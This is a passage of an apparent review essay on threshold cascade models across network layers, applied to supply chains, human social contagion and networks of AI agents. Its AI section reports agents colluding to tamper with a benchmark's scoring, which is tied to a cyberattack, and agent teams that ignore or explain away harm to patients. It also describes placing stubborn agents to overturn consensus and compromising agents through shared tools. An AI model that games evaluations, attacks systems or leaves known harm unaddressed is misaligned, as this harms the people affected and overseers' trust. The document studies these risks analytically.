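Losses can also begin outside the banking system. *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system* (2025) links a nationwide network of firms to the banks that lend to them. In the model, a carbon price pushes some firms into default, and their customers and suppliers then produce and sell less. The researchers enter these losses in each firm's accounts, work out which further firms default, and write off the banks' loans to them.

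Including the supply chain raised the banks' losses from 1.2% to 2.7% at a carbon price of €45 per tonne, and from 4.7% to 9.1% at €200 per tonne. A stress test that covered only the banks' own borrowers would have found about half the losses or slightly less. The researchers consider the losses at the lower price too small to threaten financial stability.

In a more pessimistic scenario, losses jumped to 43% of the banks' equity at a price of only €30 per tonne, because one firm at the centre of the supply network failed. This jump could not have been predicted from the average effect of adding the supply layer, which was to roughly double losses. The layer matters most when a particular firm fails, and a bank may be exposed to that firm without ever having lent to it.

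## How people combine influence from different settings

The OR, AND and weighted rules lead to very different cascade windows, but in nearly every model the choice of rule is an assumption. Even the simulations on Twitter data used thresholds and weights that the researchers chose. Researchers could support a rule by working out how people with given payoffs would act, or with data on what people do when their contacts switch.

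### Rules derived from payoffs

Kobayashi and Onaga derive threshold rules from two games. In the coordination game, where each active neighbour brings a gain a and each inactive one a loss c, a player with two layers becomes active when

$$a_1m_1+a_2m_2-c_1(k_1-m_1)-c_2(k_2-m_2)>0$$

If the ratio of c to a is the same in both layers, so is the threshold R = c/(a + c), and the condition rearranges to

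$$\frac{c_1m_1+c_2m_2}{c_1k_1+c_2k_2}>R$$

This is Yağan and Gligor's weighted rule with the costs as the weights, so a layer counts for more when people have more at stake in it. If the ratios differ, active and inactive neighbours in the same layer carry different weights, so a single weight per layer no longer describes the rule.

In the second game, being active costs 1/2, brings a private benefit α, and brings a further γ for each active neighbour. A player becomes active when α − 1/2 + γm is positive, or

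$$m>\frac{1/2-\alpha}{\gamma}$$

This threshold applies to the number of active neighbours, not their share. With two layers, γ<sub>1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>m<sub>2</sub> must exceed 1/2 − α. Suppose α is 0.2, each active friend adds 0.2 and each active online contact adds 0.1. The total must then exceed 0.3, which takes two active friends, four active online contacts, or one active friend and two active online contacts.

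Both games let a gain in one setting make up for a loss in the other, so neither produces the OR rule or the AND rule. Small changes to the coordination game can produce either one. If people can be active in one setting and opt out of the other without losing anything, they adopt if either setting gives them a net gain, which is the OR rule. If a loss in one setting outweighs any possible gain elsewhere, they adopt only if every setting gives them a net gain, which is the AND rule.

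The rule people use to combine influence from different settings may depend on the behaviour as much as on the person. Someone can use a messaging app with friends but not at work, whereas someone who grows a beard has it in both settings.

Kobayashi and Onaga also extend the cascade condition to seeds of realistic size by calculating the leading eigenvalue when a share ρ<sub>0</sub> of the network is already active. The extended condition identifies some, but not all, of the cascades that the usual condition misses.

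In the single random network with z = 6, R = 0.18 and one seed per thousand nodes, each activation initially causes about 0.93 more, so the new condition predicts no global cascade, yet one occurs. For single networks, Kobayashi and Onaga add a second-order term that does predict the cascade. Their condition for two layers has no such term, and they describe it as conservative.

The games also show why a failed cascade is weak evidence of what people want. At any density, everyone in the coordination game is best off when everyone is active. But above the upper edge of the cascade window, nobody switches, because nobody gains by switching first.

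### Measuring one person's threshold

A threshold is hard to observe in ordinary life because each person faces only one number of active contacts at a time. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 399 people for a decision at every possible number. Each participant saw an urn of 40 balls and could either take 100 points, which were worth money, or draw a ball, which earned 300 points if blue and nothing if orange. They chose separately for the cases in which none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had drawn a ball.

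In 92.9% of cases, people who would draw when a given number of peers did would also draw when more peers did, as a threshold rule requires. This figure overstates the support for a threshold rule, because people who always or never draw also fit the pattern. Peers' choices affected only 14% of participants when they could see all the balls and 90% were blue, compared with 58% when half the balls were hidden.

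Thresholds varied between products and between people. Participants who were willing to draw at all needed an average of 0.30 peers for the attractive urn with every ball visible. The average rose to 1.59 when half the balls were hidden, and to 1.83 when all were visible but only half were blue. The features of the urn and the measured traits of the participants explained 35% of the variation in thresholds. Allowing each participant a personal tendency raised this to 60%.

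These results count against using the same R for everyone, as most of the window calculations do. They also complicate the weighted rule. Yağan and Gligor suggest that a video game and a cleaning product spread differently because the layers have different weights for each product, but a difference in people's thresholds could have the same effect. Estimating the weights from how far two products spread would therefore require measuring the thresholds too.

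The experiment had only one group of peers, so it cannot show how people combine influence from different groups. The group always had four members, so two peers were always half of it, and the experiment cannot show whether people respond to the number of peers or to their share of the group.

### Advice, rice and kerosene

The Indian village study by Chandrasekhar and colleagues uses data on real network layers. In the experiment's 68 villages, surveyors asked who visited whom, who lent rice, kerosene or small sums to whom, who advised whom, and who helped with important decisions. Each of these four relationships formed a layer, in which two households were linked if either named the other. A fifth layer linked all households of the same subcaste.

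Most pairs of the surveyed layers had correlations above 0.5, but the subcaste layer was almost uncorrelated with the rest. Subcaste links so many pairs of households that most of those pairs have no other tie.

Calls about the prize promotion depended most on how central the first people told were in the advice layer. A regression that penalises every extra predictor, run at its strictest setting, kept only that layer. Centrality in the advice layer alone explained 23% of the village-to-village variation in calls. Adding three more measures, based on borrowing, subcaste and the ties present in every layer, raised this to about 33%, which was only just a statistically significant gain.

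The merged network predicted calls poorly in large part because it included subcaste links, so the result is weaker evidence for keeping layers apart than it seems. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues left these links out, the combined networks predicted calls better, and only the advice layer outperformed a weighted combination of the remaining layers.

They also compared villages by overlap, measured as the average share of relationship types that a household has with each of its neighbours. Choosing first hearers who were one standard deviation more central led to about 0.052 more calls per household in villages with below-median overlap, but only about 0.013 more in villages with above-median overlap.

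Overlap was not randomly assigned, so these villages may differ in other ways. Households having fewer contacts could also explain the result. The comparison holds the total number of links constant, so if more of those links go to the same people, each household has fewer distinct people to talk to. News would then spread less even if people responded the same way to every kind of tie.

### When a second tie to the same person helps

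Chandrasekhar and colleagues' model formalizes this argument and extends it to behaviour that needs reinforcement. Suppose a person has one link in each of two layers. Each contact is active with probability 0.2, and an active contact passes on the news through each link with probability 0.5, independently of other links. If both links lead to the same contact, the person hears the news with probability 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%. If they lead to different contacts, the probability is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Overlap lowers the probability because an inactive contact can't pass on the news through either link.

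The comparison between the two arrangements changes when a person needs to hear from contacts at least twice before adopting. Suppose someone has three links and adopts after two messages, and active contacts always pass the message on. If two of the links lead to the same contact, the person adopts exactly when that contact is active, whereas if all three lead to different people, at least two of them must be active.

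| Chance that each contact is active | Two links to one contact, one to another | Three separate contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% |

Overlap between layers therefore helps a behaviour spread while adoption is rare and hinders it once adoption is common. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a process in which people can also drop the behaviour. In their simulations on the village networks, the effect reverses in the same way when people need two messages, but overlap only hinders spread when one is enough.

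This model uses an additive rule, which counts messages from all layers towards one total. In earlier calculations, overlap made cascades harder under the OR rule and easier under the AND rule. Under this additive rule, overlap can make cascades harder or easier, depending on how far the behaviour has spread.

This assumes that a friend who is also a colleague counts twice, which none of the village data test. Chandrasekhar and colleagues interpret the lower spread in high-overlap villages as a sign that one message was enough, or that most people needed very few.

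### Separate circles on Facebook

Joining Facebook is closer to a threshold decision. *Structural diversity in social contagion* (Ugander, Backstrom and colleagues, 2012) analysed 54 million email invitations to the site, sent over eleven weeks in 2010. Each email came from one user and listed up to nine others who had the recipient's address. The researchers recorded whether the recipient joined within 14 days.

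They then looked at which of these contacts were friends with one another on Facebook. Contacts linked by a chain of friendships formed one group, which the researchers treated as a likely sign of a single social setting, such as a workplace or a family. The chance of joining rose with the number of groups. Among people whose contacts formed the same number of groups, those with more contacts were generally less likely to join.

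Several checks supported the reading that groups stood for settings:

- With two listed contacts, people were much more likely to join if the two were not friends. If the two were not friends but someone had tagged them in the same photograph, the chance fell to about the level for friends.
- When four to six contacts formed a single group, the number of friendships among them made no visible difference.
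- The pattern remained when all contacts had the same sex and country and were within five years of one another in age.

Ugander and colleagues found something similar among about 10 million new users who had between 10 and 50 friends after a week. Those whose friends formed several well-knit groups were more likely to be using the site almost daily three months later.

At first sight, this favours the AND rule, the only one that gives a clear advantage to contacts from separate settings. If a person's settings are equally large and have the same threshold, the OR rule makes two active contacts in one setting at least as effective as one in each of two settings, and the weighted rule with equal weights makes them equally effective.

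But the same pattern can arise in a population where nobody combines settings. Suppose half of people follow only their family and half only their friends, and one active contact from the group they follow is enough to persuade them. Two relatives on Facebook would persuade half the population, while one relative and one friend would persuade everyone. Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, mention this mechanism among the possible reasons for the correlation. Ugander and colleagues compared different people with different contacts, so their data cannot distinguish this mechanism from an AND rule.

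The data also leave out contacts who had not joined, so nobody can calculate the active share in each setting. The negative effect of extra contacts fits none of the three rules, since under all of them another active contact never makes a person less likely to act. The effect probably reflects who was still outside Facebook in 2010. People with many contacts on the site had perhaps already decided against joining, while people on the edge of the network had not yet decided.

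### Separating influence from similarity

Similar people tend to form links and to behave alike, so two friends may adopt the same thing without either influencing the other. The kinds of similarity also differ between layers, which makes it hard to tell whether one layer carries more influence or only connects people who are more alike.

Su and colleagues avoided this problem by changing people's contacts at random. They took about 500,000 new Twitter users and showed most of them 20 recommended accounts drawn from one, two or three clusters of accounts with similar followers. About 2% of users followed all 20, or roughly 2,500 per group. Among these users, the accounts followed by the one-cluster group were 64% more similar to one another than those followed by the three-cluster group.

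In Twitter's general population, as on Facebook, users with more varied contacts were more likely to remain active three months later. In the experiment, the groups remained active at nearly the same rate, and the confidence interval makes a difference of more than about 7% of the average rate unlikely. The correlation between varied contacts and remaining active was already much weaker among users for whom Twitter could have recommended either varied or similar accounts. This suggests that the correlation mostly reflected existing differences between users with more and less varied contacts.

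This weakens the causal reading of the Facebook study but doesn't refute it. Staying on a site is a different decision from joining one, and a cluster of recommended accounts is a poor substitute for a family or a workplace. The few users who accepted every recommendation were also unusual. Other observational results differ on the direction of the relationship. Su and colleagues cite an early study of the blogging service LiveJournal, in which people were more likely to join a group if their friends in it were closely linked to one another.

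Researchers can also use weather to isolate influence. In *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, Aral and Nicolaides (2017) studied runners who shared their activity online, and compared theories in which separate groups, mutual contacts or repeated encouragement matter most. Rain where one runner lives can keep that person at home without affecting a friend in another city, so any change in the friend's running is likely due to influence. Su and colleagues point out that this method identifies the influence but not why it was stronger among runners with more varied contacts. The link between varied contacts and stronger influence is still a correlation.

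In Honduras, Shi and colleagues used the direction of ties to distinguish influence from similarity. If one villager names another as a closest friend and the other does not reciprocate, influence should run mainly towards the villager who did the naming, while similarity alone should have the same effect in both directions. For closest-friend ties, the loss of up to 1.16 percentage points in health knowledge shrank to 0.15 points when the paths were reversed.

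The asymmetry is reasonable evidence of influence. However, the main estimates used only paths on which everyone in between had received the counselling or gave the right answer at the end. Choosing paths by their outcomes can make a well-informed neighbourhood look like a chain of influence. The conclusions held when Shi and colleagues included all paths, though the estimates varied more. They say they did not try to estimate the effect of each type of tie separately, because long chains usually mix several types.

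### What the evidence excludes

None of this evidence rules out the OR, AND or weighted rule. The studies that measure layers track the spread of news or health knowledge, which people can pick up from one conversation, and the experiment that measures thresholds has no layers. But the evidence does make it hard to defend the simpler assumptions that everyone has the same threshold and that every kind of tie matters equally.

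The AND rule is the least plausible general rule, since people clearly learn some things from a single source. It could still hold for demanding or risky behaviour, such as joining a protest. The OR rule fits behaviour that people can confine to one setting, but the support for this comes from reasoning about payoffs, not from observation.

Lazzaro and colleagues' method could settle which rule people follow for a given behaviour. Researchers could ask people with four friends and four colleagues whether they would act at each of the 25 combinations of active friends and colleagues. Someone who would act after two friends or two colleagues, but not after one of each, follows the OR rule, and no choice of weights can produce this pattern. Someone who would act after one of each, but not after all four friends alone or all four colleagues alone, follows the AND rule. If extra friends make up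 for missing colleagues at a constant rate, the weighted rule fits, and the rate gives the weights. Repeating the questions with larger groups would show whether people respond to the share of their contacts who are active or to the number.

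## How AI agents are linked through models, tools, messages and markets

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. It reads a task, uses software tools, looks at the results and continues until it considers the task finished. Agents can be linked by running on the same model, using the same tools, exchanging messages or trading in the same market. Each kind of link forms a layer of the network.

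*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists network effects among the factors that make them more likely. Two agents can fail together because one affected the other, or because something they both rely on broke. Only the first is a cascade between agents, but the second can make many agents fail at once, and those failures can seed a cascade.

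Large groups of agents already interact. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. They worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring, which led to a successful cyberattack on the company Hugging Face.

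### Shared models

An outage at a model provider stops every agent that runs only on that provider's model and has no backup. OpenAI (2026) described such an outage on 25 July. A configuration update was incompatible with an internal service that ChatGPT, the developer interface and the coding tool Codex all needed. Users saw errors for about 50 minutes until engineers reversed the update. A bug in the deployment system then let an automated process reinstall it, which caused a second disruption of about half an hour.

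Too much traffic in one place can also cause outages. On 14 July, OpenAI accidentally sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and that part overloaded and failed for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). The same could in principle happen between providers if one went down and all its customers switched to another at once.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and Grok's developer SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to affected "compute partners", but public information did not confirm a common cause. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* describes problems at Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, which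 its makers blamed on the Grok and Claude outages. A second provider therefore protects an agent only if the two providers rarely fail together and the agent can switch in time.

A faulty update can be harder to notice than an outage, because the agents keep working but do worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes:

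- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning in the coding agent Claude Code. They reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, they introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It made Claude forgetful and repetitive until they fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, they added an instruction to write less, which lowered scores on one test by 3%. They removed it on 20 April.

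The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed scattered and inconsistent, and the bug took over a week to find. Direct use of the models through the developer interface was unaffected. Agents can therefore share the software around a model as well as the model itself, and two agents on the same model do not necessarily fail together.

### Different models, same mistakes

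Agents can also fail together even when every service is working normally. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents built on one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern that the model misreads, and all five agents miss the fraud until human auditors notice it.

Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did pairs of more accurate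 models, even when they had different makers and designs.

Random picking is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this using how often other models chose the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement. They also measured how similar each pair's writing was, based on how much a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models. The pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.17, and the least similar averaged 0.09. Shared errors therefore remain after the correction, but they are less common between models that write differently.

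Having models vote on an answer does not remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

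### Tool servers

A tool server is a program that gives agents access to something outside the model, such as a file store or a calendar. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server sends the agent a list of tools with a description of each. The model selects a tool and fills in the request. The server then carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Any agent that supports MCP can use any MCP server, so developers do not have to write new code for each pairing of agent and server.

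A failing tool server may return nothing, wrong data or misleading text. One bad reply can be enough to affect an agent that has no other source to check it against, and a popular server can send the same bad reply to many agents.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted 8,401 valid projects in six marketplaces and classed over half of them as low-value or abandoned. It also found uneven maintenance, risky exposure of sensitive functions and "supply-chain monocultures", where many projects depend on the same underlying software. A fault in that software could reach agents that have no server in common. The number of projects does not show how concentrated use is, because that depends on how many of the agents' requests go to each server. Thousands of projects would offer little protection if most requests went to the same few servers.

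A fault in a shared dependency can disrupt several services at once, as happened on 23 July 2026, although that fault began in a network rather than a tool server. OpenAI (2026) reported that an infrastructure provider's maintenance system had included more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they relied on then failed or timed out, disrupting ChatGPT, the developer interface, Codex and File Search, a tool that lets models search a user's files.

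As services were recovering, the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods switched on beyond the region where the trouble had begun and dropped traffic there too. The disruption lasted almost seven hours. An automated system also caused the second wave of the outage two days later.

### How many agreeing peers it takes

Messages can carry errors, opinions and instructions from one agent to another. An agent's response to messages is far easier to measure than a person's, because experimenters can put the same question to a model hundreds of times and change one detail at a time.

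In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small open model, Mistral 7B, to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. They showed the model one of four political posts, told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated each question 200 times, for 147 values of k between 1 and 155.

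Under a fixed threshold, 2 sharers out of 10 contacts should have the same effect as 20 out of 100. In the experiment, the model shared a post at most 1% of the time in the first case and between 20% and 94% of the time in the second, depending on the post. The point at which it became more likely than not to share also changed with the number of contacts:

| Contacts | Share needed | Number needed |
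|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18% to 29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8% to 12% | 12 to 18 |

An agent with more contacts needs more of them, but a smaller fraction, to share the post. The model's threshold is therefore neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction of contacts.

For agents with few contacts, whether one sharer was enough to get them to share a post depended on its content. When one of three contacts had shared the post, the model shared the one supporting gun rights 82% of the time, but each of the other three at most 23% of the time.

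Baumann and Starnini then placed 1,000 of these agents on networks. An agent that declined to share had to decide again each time another of its contacts shared. If f(j, k) is the chance that it shares when j of its k contacts have, the chance that it has shared by the time m of them have is

$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big[1-f(j,k)\big]$$

Repeated exposure makes sharing more likely, even if an agent responds weakly each time. An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each exposure has a 27% chance of sharing by the third.

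On a random network with a mean degree of 5, posts needed between 5.9% and 20.6% of agents as seeds to reach half the population. On a network where a few agents had very many contacts, they needed between 5.6% and 14.7%. On a sparse random network with a mean degree of 2, the gun-rights post jumped to about 73% of agents from a seed of 1.6%, while the other posts spread gradually as the seed grew.

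The tree calculation from *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* predicted these results well when Baumann and Starnini used the measured responses, but failed when they used a single average response for each share of active contacts. On the network with highly connected agents, the averaged version predicted that a vanishingly small seed would set off a large cascade. The average gave every number of contacts equal weight even though few agents had many contacts, so it made typical agents look much easier to persuade than they were.

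These agents had no memory of earlier decisions and saw only a post and two numbers. Real agents can read their contacts' arguments and may know which contacts to trust. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found that trust had a large effect. They told a model with 3 billion parameters that some of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The model became more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast once three experts had accepted it, or about nine unreliable peers. It accepted even implausible forecasts after one peer had when it was instructed to be credulous, and accepted no forecasts at all when instructed to be sceptical.

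Once a belief had spread through a group of 30 agents, it usually stayed. To spread the belief, Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that never gave it up, until the rest adopted it too. They then gradually allowed those agents to change their minds, and the group kept the belief even when no permanent believers remained. Watts's model cannot produce this result because its nodes cannot deactivate.

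Larger models also conform to peer pressure, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* by asking leading models the same question many times, with and without a made-up consensus. The test follows Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people gave a unanimous group's wrong answer on about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

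### Does the shape of the network matter?

If agents need reinforcement from several peers, a belief should spread more easily in a network where an agent's contacts also know one another. Banerjee and Moghaddas found this in their groups of 30 agents. In the range where spread was uncertain, a forecast reached 67% of agents on average in clustered networks and 43% in random ones with the same mean degree. A second model showed a weaker effect in the same direction. However, the simulations converted the share of an agent's neighbours that believed the forecast into a number out of ten, so they could not reproduce the effect that Baumann and Starnini had measured for the number of contacts.

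Passaro and colleagues studied much larger groups, of up to 100,000 simulated agents. In each round of a game, two agents each chose one of two words and scored points if they matched. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. To avoid querying a language model at every step, the researchers used choice probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models. After a population of 10,000 had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some of its members with agents that always used the other.

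On the most unequal network, the median share of such agents needed to overturn the established word was:

- 3% if they took the best-connected positions
- 16% if they took random positions
- 35% if they took the least-connected positions

Well-connected agents take part in more rounds, so a stubborn agent with many contacts reaches more of the population. An attacker could exploit this without breaking into any agent, by placing stubborn but otherwise ordinary agents in well-connected positions.

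In some populations, the preferred word was harder to replace when any agent could meet any other. For Microsoft's Phi-4, replacing it took a median of 29% of agents under that condition, but 13% when each agent had only four contacts. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite effect, with 24% when any agent could meet any other and 31% with four contacts. Results from one model may therefore not hold for another on the same network.

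Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. He measured how eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters revised their stated probability that a claim was true after hearing from a peer. In simulations of 10,000 agents, based on 73,080 of these exchanges, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final beliefs.

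His explanation is that a model tends to drift in one direction whatever its peers believe. If the average belief starts at m(0) and rises by b in each round, then after T rounds it is

$$m(T)=\min\{1,\;m(0)+Tb\}$$

If belief starts at 30% and drifts up by one percentage point per round, the population is certain after 70 rounds on any network. Populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims.

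The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Passaro and colleagues also found that the network seldom changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network, so a model's own bias may decide what a population settles on. The network had more effect on how quickly agents agreed, which was up to twelve times slower on the sparsest network, and on how many stubborn agents it took to overturn a word.

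*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that denser networks of fact-checking agents agree sooner but can spread confident errors, and that networks built around one central agent depend heavily on that agent's competence.

Evidence from agents outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *MoltNet* found that hostile early posts in Moltbook threads were followed by more conflict in later replies, though agents seldom escalated disputes and tended to withdraw. This suggests that hostility spreads through messages, but a contentious topic could also provoke both the early hostility and the later conflict.

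### Agents that leave problems to one another

An error can also persist because each agent in a team assumes that someone else will deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The manager divided the task into eight parts, one for each programmer.

In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

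Teams of agents made the less safe choice, catching fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, or about 16 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. When teams noticed harm, they were also more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams, and this difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and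 fixing. By this measure, the three behaviours explain 84% of the gap.

That figure comes from a statistical adjustment, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points). These behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

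Dividing the work is enough to cause this kind of failure, without any threshold of failing peers, because each agent sees its own part as its only responsibility. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably solve the problem, but a designated safety lead combined with a written safety specification usually did.

### Markets

In a market, agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. One agent's sale lowers a price that every other agent sees, much as one bank's fire sale reduces the value of other banks' holdings. Moving the price enough to change what others do usually takes one very large trader or many small ones acting alike. Agents are more likely to act alike when their judgements are similar.

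*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, while the typical figure between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of similar size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

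independent forecasters. For the three models this comes to 1.2, and for three people to between 1.9 and 2.5. Even a very large number of models with the same correlation would be worth only 1.3 independent forecasters. Traders who relied on different models could therefore still misjudge the same event in the same direction and place similar orders.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to study the effect of shared judgements. They had 20 language models rate real CVs against real job descriptions. In the simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, roughly as many as with five or six independent firms. If all 20 models were available, firms picking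 the same model by chance would alone raise the figure only to about 3%. If all firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people and excluded the other 75%.

Some exclusion is reasonable, because a few applicants may be a poor fit for the job by any standard. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that similar rankings can benefit applicants on average, because those with several offers can choose between them and firms still hire about as many people. The simulation has no cascade, because no firm changes its ranking after seeing whom the others have rejected. If firms treated a long job search as a bad sign, a few early rejections could lead to more.

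## Applying the threshold models to AI agents

No published study appears to have applied a multiplex threshold model to AI agents, though several cover parts of the problem. Baumann and Starnini measured how agents respond to their contacts in a single layer. *Contagion Networks* (2026) also used one layer, and found that a preference passed between agents faded along a chain but grew in a fully connected group. *Looking Forward* (2025) describes failures that spread within and between the layers of an AI system, but does not use a threshold model. We therefore have to infer which response rules fit AI agents from how the agents are built, and the calculations show what the models imply, not how agents have behaved.

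Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, come closest to a two-layer model. One agent can compromise another through a technical link, such as a shared tool, or by persuading it with a message. For each channel, they multiply an agent's average number of links by the chance of transmission to get the average number of further agents that a compromised agent compromises. Under their assumptions about infectiousness, the numbers for the two channels can be added. If each is 0.6, neither channel can sustain an outbreak alone, but together they give 1.2 and can, so checking only the technical links would miss the risk.

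This model has no thresholds, since one exposure can be enough to infect an agent. Healthy neighbours don't reduce the risk of infection, so adding another channel can only make outbreaks easier. The model therefore leaves out cases in which an extra layer blocks a cascade.

### Which rule fits which agent

An agent that needs several tools and stops when any one is missing follows the OR rule, where each kind of tool is a layer and "active" means failed. If the agent can use several servers for the same tool, it stops only when all of them are down. Kluge and Kuehn used this rule for firms and their suppliers.

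If "active" means acting on a false claim, an agent that acts only when separate channels confirm the claim follows the AND rule. For example, a payment agent might require both a message from the supplier's agent and a matching entry in a delivery database. If "active" instead means stopped, the same agent follows the OR rule, because it can't pay anyone if either channel fails. Requiring confirmation therefore makes it harder for false claims to spread but easier for outages to.

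An agent that forms one judgement from messages, tool results and prices together follows something like the weighted rule. This may well be the most common case, since a language model usually receives all its information in one block of text. But nobody has measured the weights or shown that a model adds up evidence this way.

The AND rule protects an agent less if its channels tend to fail together. Suppose each channel wrongly approves a false invoice 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both channels approve it 0.25% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 2.6%. If both channels rely on one model that makes the same mistakes in each, the rate is 5%, no better than with one channel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model share blind spots and are less able to correct each other's errors.

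### A shared model is a hub

Threshold models fit links between peers reasonably well, but not links to a shared model or tool server. In a threshold model, healthy neighbours dilute the effect of a failed one. If a modeller counts an agent's ten peers and its one model provider as neighbours, a provider outage means that 9% of the agent's neighbours have failed. With a threshold of R = 0.18, the threshold model predicts that the agent keeps working, but it has actually stopped.

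The dependence also runs mostly one way, since a single agent's failure doesn't normally bring down its provider. The provider is better described as a hub outside the network. Its failure disables many agents at once and so acts as a large seed fraction.

Adding more agents averages out independent failures, but Nagaraj and Lee prove that it does not dilute a shared shock. Suppose a shared model has a 1% chance of failing, and every agent fails if it does. The expected loss is 1% of the agents, but the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is 20%, however many agents there are.

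### How large a failure starts a cascade

The two-layer recursion shows how a hub failure can affect a network that looks safe. In one example, 100,000 agents exchange messages in a random network with a mean degree of 10. At R = 0.18, the cascade window ends at a mean degree of 5.76, so this network is well above it. On average, each later failure directly causes about 0.10 more, and a single initial failure leads to about 0.33 further failures in total.

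If we now add a sparse layer in which agents hand work to one another, with a mean degree of 0.5, and all agents follow the OR rule, each failure directly causes 0.73 more on average. A single failed agent then brings down about three others on average before the spread stops.

To find how many simultaneous failures the network can absorb, set the old and new values in the recursion equal, with messages as layer 1 and hand-offs as layer 2. Almost no agent has more than five hand-off partners, so 1 − a<sub>2</sub> and 1 − b<sub>2</sub> are both very close to e<sup>−q₂/2</sup>. The two equations then give the seed fraction at which a cascade would come to rest at any chosen value of q<sub>1</sub>:

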